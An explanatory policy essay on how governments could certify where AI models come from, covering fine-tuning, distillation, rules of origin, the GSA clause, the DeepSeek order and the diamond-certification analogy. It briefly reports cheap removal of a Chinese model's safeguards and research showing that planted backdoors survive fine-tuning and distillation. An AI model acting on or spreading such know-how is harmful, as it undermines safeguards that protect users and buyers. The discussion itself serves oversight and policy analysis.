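# Certifying where an AI model comes from and what it does, across allied countries

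## What a certificate for an AI model would have to say

Certifying an AI model means vouching, in a form others can check, for where it comes from or what it does. Governments and buyers have long relied on certificates for goods. Rough diamonds cross borders with a government document about their source, and coffee is labeled organic after an inspector visits the farm. Certification is new for AI models, but the demand for it has become political. In November 2026, American officials were weighing a rule that would make companies publish their use of Chinese models. To comply, companies would need to know which of their models are Chinese, which is harder than it sounds because of how developers make models.

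### How developers make a model

A model that answers questions or writes computer code consists mainly of its weights, which are billions of numbers that a program combines with the user's text to calculate a reply. Training sets those numbers. Software running on many specialised chips repeatedly feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Developers call the total amount of calculation "compute" and often use it to measure how much work went into a model. Anyone who has the finished weights can run, copy and alter the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

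Training a model from scratch is expensive, so many firms take a base model trained by someone else and continue training it on their own material, which is fine-tuning in the broad sense. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, built Composer 2, a model for writing software, this way. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared candidates on internal tests and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The team first trained it further on a large body of text, most of it code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On SWE-bench Multilingual,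 a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7, while the base model scored 65.1 in Cursor's set-up and 73.0 according to Moonshot. The extra training therefore changed the model a great deal for Cursor's purposes and perhaps very little for others. The training used graphics chips in three regions, and an outside firm, Fireworks AI, generated the attempts on clusters in the United States and Europe.

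A model can also get its abilities from another model whose weights its developer never held. Developers can transfer abilities through synthetic data, which is training text that a model wrote. In this process, called distillation, a newer "student" model trains on answers from an older "teacher", often at much lower cost. The Edge Singapore reports that AI companies tolerate distillation for smaller systems, but their terms of use forbid using it to replicate a leading model without permission. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report. If the agencies are right, an American product built on a Chinese model may contain abilities that the Chinese developer took from an American model.

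Merging complicates descent further. A developer combines the weights of two models of the same design, usually descendants of one base model, by averaging them or using another formula. The result is a working model with two parents and almost no training compute of its own. Finally, hosting means running a finished model on servers to answer customers' requests, and those servers may be in a country that had no part in making the model.

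### The parts of a certificate

Every certificate attaches a claim to an object. An issuer makes the claim, and a relying party acts on it without repeating the issuer's check. For a parcel of rough diamonds, the claim is that the stones have a legitimate source, the issuer is the exporting government, and the relying party is the customs officer in the importing country. The parcel travels in a sealed container, because otherwise the same certificate could accompany any stones.

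A certificate for a model can make two kinds of claim. A claim of origin assigns the model to a country under some legal rule. A property claim describes what the model does or how its developer made it, such as that it refuses to help with break-ins or that its training text contained no medical records. People often want a claim of origin as a stand-in for a property claim. The congressional report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and Bot Mutiny lists this among the committees' reasons for concern about Chinese models in general. But writing insecure code is a property, which a Chinese model may lack and a model with an American label may have inherited. According to research reported in Townsend (2026), *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, country-of-origin labels can obscure both a model's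 upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherits from them.

Both sorts of claim depend on the model's provenance, which is its whole history of makers, places, earlier models and data. In AI policy the word more often refers to whether a picture or a text came from a machine. Ajunwa and Chang (2026), in *Governing A.I. Across Borders*, complain that international efforts have concentrated on the provenance of outputs and largely neglected where training data come from. A certificate for a model has to cover the origin of its training data.

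A cryptographic hash replaces the seal on the container. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, so the hash of a terabyte file containing a trillion one-byte weights fits on one line of a form. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit of the file changes roughly half the bits of the string, in no predictable pattern. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string.

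The issuer computes the hash of the weights it has examined, writes the hash beside the claim, and signs the whole document with a secret key. The buyer computes the hash of the file that arrived, compares it with the hash in the document, and checks the signature with the issuer's public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the buyer has exactly the weights that the issuer examined.

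A matching hash shows only that a model is the one the certificate describes. The certificate's claims about the model may still be false if the issuer was misled. Developers also routinely round weights to fewer digits so that a model costs less to run. The rounded copy behaves almost like the original but has a different hash, so it needs a new certificate that refers back to the old one. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the file and so cannot compute a hash. They have to rely on the host's word, or on a signed statement from the host's hardware, for which weights produced the answer.

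### How models differ from diamonds and ore

A hash ties a certificate to its model more securely than any seal can tie one to a parcel of stones, but stones are better suited to certification in most other respects.

Inspectors can compare a country's diamond production with its exports, and a surplus of exports suggests smuggling. They can't make this comparison for AI models, because someone can copy a model any number of times without loss of quality, and the original stays where it was.

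A downloaded model does not pass through customs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, contrasts AI models with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. That equipment stays where it is installed, whereas a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose buyers never learn what is inside. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures are therefore a poor guide to how widely companies use the models. Downloads are easier to count, and the committees put the Chinese share at 41 per cent over a year on the leading repository of open models,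 but that count does not show what happened to the copies.

Alteration is a worse problem for models than for most goods, because it is cheap and the certificate may already be in circulation. The committees cite an assessment of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Removing the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. A certificate describing the model's refusals would have been accurate when issued but wrong about the altered copy, and the hash would reveal the change only to a buyer who computed it. A claim about the model's descent would still be true, because the altered copy descends from the same base.

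The last difference is that a laboratory can assay ore to find out what is in it, but nobody can identify a model's parent by looking at the trillion numbers that make it up. Buyers of Composer 2 had this problem. When Cursor launched the model in March 2026, its announcement did not mention that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi. VentureBeat reported that within hours a developer who goes by Fynn had routed the tool's traffic through a debugging server and found the model's identifier in plain text. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) relates that Cursor's Lee Robinson then confirmed the base, adding that it accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model. In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that it was "a miss" not to mention Kimi. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison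 (2026) quotes, and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI. Although the partnership was authorised, Cursor's customers had no way of knowing that the model was built on Kimi until Fynn found the identifier. If Cursor had changed the identifier, outsiders would have had to infer the model's parent from its behaviour.

### The American disclosure plan

Three people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a story AsiaOne ran on 20 November 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan was meant to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether it was gaining ground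 or would become a formal rule. It would fit Washington's general approach, which Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes as technical defences, procurement bans and domestic competition in place of a blanket prohibition.

The two House committees published their report the same day. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's twelve recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI "bill of materials" (a list of what went into a model) and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, also welcomed the disclosure plan.

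Reuters' informants gave Airbnb as an example. It runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American servers. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb replied that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses a limited number of "China-origin" ones, only through approved American providers that keep the data separate. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the news agency, also uses Qwen. A spokesperson said it had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality.

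These replies answer different questions. Server location affects who can see the data, and the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Safety and neutrality are properties of the retrained model. Only the phrases "US-origin" and "China-origin" relate to what the officials want published, and Reuters reported no definition of either. A company that had heavily retrained Qwen could not tell from the plan, as reported, whether it had anything to disclose.

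Industry's main objection predates the plan. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and others published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they said would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). A duty to disclose restricts nothing by itself, so the letter is relevant to the plan only to the extent that publicity works as a deterrent, which is the hope behind the plan.

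Beijing objects to the whole effort. The Chinese Embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposes politicising trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances". In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, industry experts called the congressional inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. DoorDash's evidence gives the warning about costs limited support. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families on more than a trivial scale. It estimated that replacing one of them, deep inside a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost at once. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, has told the committees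 that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

A more practical difficulty is that a company can disclose only what it knows. On the morning of Composer 2's launch, a firm whose programmers used it could have declared in good faith that it used no Chinese AI. The American government has the same problem as any other buyer. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations. A disclosure rule would therefore need a reliable statement from further up the supply chain.

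### An invented example

Suppose a Canadian firm sells a model named Tern, which has the following history.

| Element | Where | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | published in China | 1,000 units |
| Further training by the Canadian firm | on chips in Norway | 100 units |
| Text for the further training | written by an American model | not counted |
| Customers | buyers in Germany and a US federal agency | none |

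People who accept every line of this table can still disagree about where Tern comes from. By compute it is about 91 per cent Chinese, since the base accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100 units. But the last training took place in Norway, a Canadian firm decided what the model should be, and the model learned most recently from an American one. The base accounts for a much smaller share of Composer 2. If the training of Kimi K2.5 counts as 1,000 units, Robinson's figure implies that Cursor added about 3,000. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85 per cent, or nearly 5,700 units.

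A certificate for Tern could record how the model was made without assigning it a nationality. It would list the hashes of Tern's weights and of the Chinese base, the place and amount of the Norwegian training, and the name of the American model that wrote the text. The German buyers and the US agency could then apply their own governments' rules to the same facts. A certificate that gave only a country's name would be useful only where the buyer's government shared the issuer's definition of nationality. The hash of the base identifies the file the Canadian firm says it started from, but the issuer would have to check separately whether Tern really descends from that file. Any claim about Tern's properties, for example that its code is no less secure when a prompt touches on Chinese politics, would need its own test and would not cover a copy that a customer had trained further.

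## Deciding what counts as a model's origin

Customs officers have long had to assign a single country of origin to goods made in several countries, because tariffs, quotas, sanctions and labels depend on it. Their methods are the obvious starting point for a model like Tern, although governments have never agreed on one method even for physical goods. A 1994 agreement committed World Trade Organization members to work out common rules of origin for ordinary trade within a few years. Negotiators have still not finished, so two allied countries can assign different origins to the same shirt.

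### The customs tests

Origin is easiest to decide for goods "wholly obtained" in one country, such as ore from its mines or calves born and raised on its farms. Almost no large model could qualify, because even a firm that trains a model from scratch in one building uses text from websites in dozens of countries.

For manufactured goods, many trade agreements rely on a change of tariff heading, the number that customs authorities give each kind of good. The manufacturer's country becomes the origin if the finished product has a different heading from its foreign materials. Wheat has heading 1001 and wheat flour has 1101, so if an Italian miller makes flour from Canadian wheat, the flour is Italian. Officers like the test because they need to know only what went in and what came out. The test doesn't work for models, because a downloaded file has no heading. If legislators created a heading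 for AI models, Tern and its Chinese base would both belong to it, and no amount of further training could change a model's origin.

Other rules set a minimum share of value. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for instance, 75 per cent of a passenger car's value must come from the region. One common formula is:

local share = (price − value of foreign materials) ÷ price

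Suppose the Canadian firm sells a licence to Tern for $1 million, having paid $50,000 for the text that the American model wrote and nothing for the Chinese base. The local share is then (1,000,000 − 50,000) ÷ 1,000,000, or 95 per cent, and the calculation leaves out the Chinese base, which contributed most to Tern. A value test works when firms pay roughly what their inputs are worth, but they pay nothing for open-weight models.

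A certifier could measure compute instead of value. By that measure, only 100 of Tern's 1,100 units, or 9 per cent, were used in Norway. The European Commission uses a compute ratio for a related purpose. Under its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a firm that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Tern's ratio is 100 to 1,000, well below that threshold, while Composer 2's is about 3,000 to 1,000. But an origin rule based on compute would have to specify what to count. If writing Tern's training text with the American model took 200 units, and the rule included them, Norway's share would fall to about 8 per cent. A firm could also get a more favourable label by running extra training that did nothing useful.

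When no formula applies, customs officers fall back on a test called substantial transformation. In the United States, it goes back to a 1908 Supreme Court case about corks. The brewer Anheuser-Busch had imported corks from Spain, then washed, steamed and coated them so that they would not spoil its beer. It argued that it had manufactured them in America. The court disagreed, because manufacture requires a new article with "a distinctive name, character, or use", and the treated corks were still corks. Under a similar test in the EU's customs code, a good originates where it last underwent substantial, economically justified processing that produced a new product or marked an important stage of manufacture. EU rules also list operations too minor to count, such as sorting, washing and repackaging.

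Thomson Reuters' statement that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen sounds a lot like this test, though the spokesperson may not have had customs law in mind. It is hard to decide what would make a retrained model a new article. A new name proves little, since anyone can rename a file. Use is a better guide, but a general model can already do most of what its specialised versions do. Character could mean measured behaviour, but then the answer depends on the measurement. Composer 2 far outscored its base on Cursor's own benchmark but barely beat Moonshot's figure for the base on the public one. One official could cite the first result to call Composer 2 a new product, and another could cite the second to call it the same article, like the washed cork.

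American precedent on software tends to be lenient. In procurement cases, customs officials have held that compiling source code from one country into a working program in another can count as a substantial transformation. If they treated training the same way, the 100 units in Norway could be enough to make Tern Norwegian. European officials could be stricter, and might put rounding the weights or averaging two models on the list of operations that never count. Either way, the model's origin is the last country where it was substantially transformed, and the label omits everything done before that.

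### Fuel from Russian crude

Sanctions on Russian oil showed how much that disappearance can matter. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned most imports of Russian crude. Refineries in India and Turkey kept buying it, turned it into diesel and jet fuel, and sold some of the fuel to Europe. Refining moves oil from tariff heading 2709 to 2710, and it is a substantial transformation by any reasonable standard. The fuel therefore counted as Indian or Turkish, and importing it was legal. The American ban had the same gap because it did not cover Russian goods that a foreign manufacturer had substantially transformed.

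The EU closed its gap in July 2025 without changing the definition of origin. Diesel refined in India still counts as Indian, but the EU separately banned fuel made from Russian crude, with effect from 21 January 2026. Importers must now show where the crude came from, unless the fuel comes from Canada, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or the United States. Officials also presume that a country that exports more crude than it imports made its fuel from its own crude. Under the Commission's guidance, the test for a refinery that switches between suppliers is whether it processed Russian crude in the 60 days before shipment.

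Refiners adapted before the ban began. Reliance Industries runs two adjacent refineries at Jamnagar in India, one for export and one for the Indian market. In November 2025 it announced that it had stopped bringing Russian crude into the export refinery, but it could still use Russian crude in the other. The G7 and the EU applied a similar ban to Russian diamonds cut and polished in India.

A rule for AI models could follow the same pattern. Tern would count as Canadian or Norwegian for all ordinary purposes, with a separate condition about its base model. This is probably the most useful idea from customs law, because officials would not have to argue over whether further training made a new product. However, three features of the oil rule would need to change.

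The EU wanted to reduce Russia's income, and Indian refineries pay somebody in Russia for every barrel of Russian oil they buy. Airbnb and DoorDash, however, paid nothing to the developers of the Chinese models they use. A government that restricts descendants of Chinese models therefore needs a reason other than reducing the developers' income, such as hidden faults in the weights, and should check that the reason applies to the descendants.

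Tracing a model's origin can also take more steps than tracing diesel's. An importer who traces diesel back one step, to the crude oil it was refined from, has found its origin, but Tern's base model may itself have been built on an earlier model or trained on another model's outputs. A rule for models therefore has to specify how many generations count.

The exemption for partner countries would fail outright for AI models. It makes sense for oil because the exempt countries had restricted Russian crude themselves or had little reason to refine it, but Canada has no general ban on Chinese models. If the EU copied the list unchanged, Tern would arrive in Germany from an exempt country and nobody would ask about its base model.

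### Six facts instead of one label

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer the most careful list so far of the facts officials should look for if they want to check more than a model's label. The paper comes from Cisco, a network-equipment company that also sells security products, and VAIL, a smaller firm that develops technology for fingerprinting models. Both stand to gain if governments demand technical checks, but governments can use the list without buying anything from either company. Chang, Shah and colleagues decline to recommend particular restrictions. They argue that the evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to prevent.

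The right-hand column below matches each of the list's six entries to the worries governments most often cite as reasons for asking about origin.

| Kind of fact | What it covers | Risks it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | who developed, released, licensed or distributed the model | legal compulsion of the developer; industrial policy |
| Model-weight provenance | earlier models, fine-tuning, merges and other changes to the weights | inherited faults; dependence on a foreign developer |
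| Data provenance | sources of the training and test data, and changes to them | inherited faults, including planted data |
| Model-mediated training influence | other models that wrote training text, labelled it or scored answers | inherited habits and errors; industrial policy |
| Operational control | who hosts the model, updates it or keeps technical authority over it | legal compulsion of the host; sudden loss of service |
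| Behavioural characteristics | measurable similarities to other models | clues to hidden ancestry |

Legal compulsion means that a government orders a company to hand over data or change a product. If a Chinese company runs a model on its own servers, the Chinese government could demand users' prompts. It can't obtain prompts this way from a copy of the same weights on a server in Virginia that the company cannot reach. But it could have pressured the developer before release, so the developer's identity still matters for a downloaded copy. Operational control and organisational attribution can therefore point to different countries, a difference that a single label hides.

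Inherited faults depend mainly on the weights. A developer can plant a backdoor, meaning behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training designed to remove them. In other experiments, a specially built backdoor passed from teacher to student through distillation. Chang and colleagues add that these results do not show that every trait survives every change. But the results do undermine the assumption behind substantial transformation, which is that enough processing produces something new, because a retrained model with a new purpose and a new owner can still contain an old backdoor.

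Dependence is harder to determine. Unlike a firm that rents access by the month, a firm that has downloaded its base model can keep using it whatever the Chinese developer does, but it may still depend on that developer for the next version. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one deeply embedded model would take up to six months gives some idea of how difficult switching can be.

Industrial policy is a separate reason to care about a model's origin. A government that wants a domestic AI industry cares where the skills, chips and profits are, and a foreign model doesn't help with that, however safe it is. Compute share and the developer's nationality are sensible measures for this purpose, but they provide little evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

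Chang and colleagues reserve the term "model provenance" for the descent of the weights. Under the standard they use, formal distillation counts as descent, but training on text that another model wrote does not. The American model therefore influenced Tern but was not its ancestor. Others will define descent differently, since both methods train a new model on an older one's output, and a government that wanted to catch copied abilities would have good reason to count both.

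The paper's example is Nemotron, a family of models from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia built some of them on Qwen weights and documented this. A procurement officer who looked only at the publisher would classify them all as American.

### The American contract clause

The United States has nearly turned such distinctions into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from, spent most of 2026 rewriting an AI clause, 552.239-7001. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, date the first draft to 6 March and the revision to 17 June.

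The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have limited contractors and their suppliers to "American AI Systems", meaning systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also prohibited foreign systems, including "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Within 30 days of winning a contract, the contractor would have had to disclose every AI system it used to do the work. It would also have been responsible for any supplier whose AI it used.

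The draft combined two tests that can give different results. The definition of an American system depended on where developers did the work, while the ban on components depended on who did it or controlled it. An American company that trained a model on rented chips in Norway would have passed the nationality test and probably failed the location test. A foreign company's laboratory in California would have had the opposite problem. GSA also did not define "component". Read literally, the word could cover chips, and hardly any leading model would then have qualified, because a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the advanced chips that American developers use.

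Contractors objected strongly, and the law firm Crowell's alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June text as a substantial revision. In place of the ban, GSA proposed that contractors maximise their use of models from American-controlled companies. This is a preference, so a contractor with a good reason could still choose another model. The new draft was also narrower, with a title that referred to data in large language models instead of AI systems in general.

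PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed a shift towards "risk-based foreign-ownership screening" but wanted a clearer scope, a phased start and lighter compliance work. Its most telling objection was that the flowdown duties for developers of open-weight models are unworkable. Flowdown is the practice of copying a contract's terms into every subcontract beneath it. A firm that downloads weights under a public licence has negotiated nothing with the publisher, and a company in Hangzhou has no reason to sign an American procurement clause for a customer it does not know.

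GSA released the final text in October, and it took effect on the 19th. The law firm Wiley summarises it in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. Contractors must pass its terms down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the model. But the clause answers much of PSC's objection, because contractors need not pass down the terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control where these concern a "Fully Open Model" or an "Open-LLM Component".

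GSA defined a Fully Open Model as one whose developer has published the weights, the code and the training data. An Open-LLM Component is free and open-source software, available as source code, that anyone may study, change and pass on. An Open-Weight Model, which GSA defined separately, has public weights but no public training code and data. Qwen and Kimi fit that description. Whether either could also count as an Open-LLM Component depends on whether a file of weights under a permissive licence is "source code", which programmers have disagreed about for years.

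The exemption also removes only the duty to pass the terms down. The prime contractor remains responsible for its own compliance, and GSA expects it to show that compliance through flowdowns, subcontractor attestations and records of its due diligence. For a product built on Qwen, the company selling to the government has to find out what is in the model, because it can't make Alibaba promise anything. Almost nobody could meet GSA's original definition of nationality. The final version, which requires contractors to look into foreign connections and keep the paperwork, is vaguer but far more practical. It also makes the quality of the evidence matter much more than it would have under a simple ban.

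### The order against DeepSeek

The day after the clause took effect, the government published a much stricter rule about a single company. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and to remove the ones they had. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Federal Register notice of 20 October reproduces Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, dated 24 July. The order is based on a 2018 law on security in federal supply chains. It does not cover national security systems, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) adds that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

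The DHS order names DeepSeek, which avoids having to define what makes a model Chinese, but it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording plainly covers an American firm's assistant that runs on DeepSeek weights, and most likely covers a model fine-tuned from them. It is much less clear whether it covers a model trained on DeepSeek's answers but not built from its weights. Read literally, it could even cover an accounting program whose author used DeepSeek to write some of the code. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge, and that would be true even on the narrowest reading of the order.

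Most of the reasons DHS gave concern DeepSeek's own service: its servers are in China, it collects personal information when users open accounts, and Chinese law gives the security services wide access to private companies' systems. These reasons are about operational control, so they do not apply to a copy of the weights on an American server. DHS also warned that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Only that concern extends to downloaded weights and models derived from them, and it is also the one that a technical examination of the model could help settle.

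Agencies that need more time can request an exception within 60 days of the order if they have a "compelling justification", such as harm to an essential function. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If counted from 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. An agency may have received its copy of the order in July, but a small supplier with DeepSeek somewhere in its product might not have learned of the order until after the deadline.

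### South Korea and the borrowed encoder

South Korea's government took up the question of origin through industrial policy. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete for public support, including scarce chips, in a programme to build national AI models. The ministry wanted models that Koreans had designed and trained "from scratch", so that the country would not depend on foreign ones. It had not defined the term in detail, and around the turn of the year outsiders began accusing several teams of borrowing. One of them, the start-up Upstage, responded by opening its training records to inspection.

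The charge against Naver, the country's largest search company, was harder to dismiss. Naver's entry could interpret images as well as text. Models of this kind usually have a separate vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers that the language model can process. Developers who compared the files found that the weights of Naver's encoder almost exactly matched those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver did not deny this, but said it had chosen a proven encoder for compatibility with other systems and could replace it with its own technology. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said the brain was entirely its own work.

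The ministry announced the first-round results in January 2026. Naver's scores put it among the top four teams, but the ministry disqualified it for using foreign weights unchanged. Officials allowed teams to use open-source designs but required them, at a minimum, to reset the weights and do the training themselves. Resetting replaces the weights with fresh starting values, so they retain nothing that another developer's model has learned. Naver said it respected the decision and did not compete for the replacement place that the ministry then opened. The second round followed in August 2026.

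The Korean rule has advantages as a definition. It depends on a physical fact about a file, which an inspector with both sets of weights can often check. It applies regardless of how much a team improved a borrowed part or how little the part cost. It also fits the programme's purpose fairly well, since a team that has never trained an encoder hasn't shown that it can.

Naver's defence still has some merit. The encoder was one part of a much larger system, and Naver could keep using its copy even if Alibaba stopped publishing models. If the worry was that a foreign company might cut off the supply, relying on a frozen copy of an encoder is a minor weakness. The ministry's test of independence is also strict about weights but does not cover the other model-mediated influences that Chang and colleagues list. A team could start from random weights, train on millions of answers from a Chinese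 model, and pass. Its model would owe much of its knowledge to the Chinese model but contain none of that model's weights.

### Tern under each rule

The following table applies these rules to Tern. Some of the rules cover Korean entries or cargoes of diesel and would never apply to Tern in practice. For those, the table shows what would happen if a government adopted the same principle for models.

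| Rule | Deciding fact | Result for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly obtained | every input from one country | no country qualifies |
| Change of tariff heading | base and product under different headings | training in Norway changes nothing |
| Share of value | cost of foreign inputs | up to 95 per cent local, because the base was free |
| Share of compute | where the training took place | 91 per cent Chinese, 9 per cent Norwegian |
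| Substantial transformation | whether further training made a new product | Norwegian if it did, Chinese if it did not |
| Refined-oil principle, applied to Chinese models | origin of the base | barred, unless Canada is exempt |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | place of development; nationality of every component's maker | barred |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | control of the supplier | allowed, but American suppliers preferred |
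| GSA clause in force | foreign connections and the contractor's evidence about them | contractor must investigate and keep records |
| DeepSeek order | use of DeepSeek in development | barred if the base is DeepSeek's |
| Korean weights rule | whether the team reset and trained all the weights | fails |

The value and compute tests give nearly opposite results for the same history. The Canadian firm appears in the table mainly as a supplier because customs tests are based on where processing happens, and the only work done in Canada was deciding what to build. A government that thinks those decisions matter most would have to base its rule on the developer's nationality, as GSA did in June, and accept that such a rule ignores the Chinese base model.

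The American agency probably most needs to know who runs Tern and what Tern inherited from its base model. Tern could carry a backdoor from the base even on the agency's own server, and its Norwegian training and Canadian owner are not reasons to rule that out. The German buyers may care more about whether they can keep Tern running if a supplier withdraws. But applying any rule in the table that depends on the base requires knowing which base was used, and so far the only evidence is the Canadian firm's own statement.

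## Deciding who must vouch for origin

Governments have made different parties vouch for the origin of diamonds, metals and clothing where they wanted more than a seller's word. Under the Kimberley Process, the exporting country's government certifies each parcel of rough diamonds. American and European rules on "conflict minerals", metals whose sale may finance armed groups, make companies investigate their suppliers and report. An American law keeps out goods from Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, until the importer proves that they were made without forced labour.

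| | Rough diamonds | Conflict minerals | Goods linked to Xinjiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches | the exporting government | the company that uses or imports the metal | the importer |
| For what | no stone in the parcel financed rebels | the company looked for links to armed groups and responded to what it found | no forced labour at any stage of production |
| If nobody knows the origin | the parcel should get no certificate | the company may report that it does not know | the goods stay out |

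The last row matters as much as the first, because for much of the trade in these goods nobody does know.

### How governments certify diamonds

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola, Sierra Leone and Liberia paid for their wars partly with diamonds. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners negotiated a response for three years and launched it in 2003. The founding text, *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, places the duties on participating governments.

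To send a parcel of diamonds from Sierra Leone to Belgium, for example, an exporter brings the stones to an office designated by Sierra Leone's government. Officials there issue a certificate and seal the parcel in a tamper-resistant container. They email the weight, value and origin to their Belgian counterparts, who inspect the seal, open the container and compare the contents with the certificate. The Belgian office then confirms receipt, and the certificate must remain available for at least three years. Some of these steps, including the email and the opening of the container, are only recommended. The text also encourages, but does not require, officials to ask the exporter to declare that the stones are not conflict diamonds.

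Members may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Since members produce and buy nearly all the world's rough diamonds, a producer that stays out has almost no legal customers. Members also publish trade figures every quarter and production figures twice a year. In 2004 the scheme removed the Republic of Congo after a review found that it was exporting far more diamonds than its mines could produce.

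Members can send review missions to one another, but only if the country under review agrees to the visit, its terms and who takes part. The mission's report goes on a restricted part of the scheme's website. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a change.

The scheme depends most on the officials who issue certificates, but they often know the least about where the diamonds came from. Many African diamonds come from small diggings far from any town, and traders carry them across borders in their pockets. Mitchell, who had audited two countries for the scheme, reports in *A more formal engagement* (2012) that officials in Liberia certified stones from Sierra Leone, and that officials in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) certified stones from Angola.

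Kimberley's controls also end once somebody cuts or polishes the stone. An AI scheme modeled closely on Kimberley would certify Tern's Chinese base model but stop applying when the Canadian firm began its training in Norway.

### What the embargoes stopped

Kimberley's members have officially found conflict diamonds in only two places. They embargoed Côte d'Ivoire in 2005, when rebels held the diamond fields in the north, and the Central African Republic from 2013 to 2024. Mitchell found that the Ivorian ban had no apparent effect on the trade, because dealers moved the stones through existing informal networks. *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, a joint statement by the Belgian research institute IPIS and several campaign groups, says that hundreds of thousands of carats were smuggled out despite the two embargoes and that the scheme stopped only a handful of shipments. The statement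 gives no source for the carat figure, and nobody can count smuggled stones directly, but no defender of the scheme seems to have offered a lower one.

Enforcement also hurt people outside the embargoed areas. When Ghana was suspected of passing on Ivorian stones, the scheme suggested temporarily halting Ghanaian exports, and local people lost much of their income.

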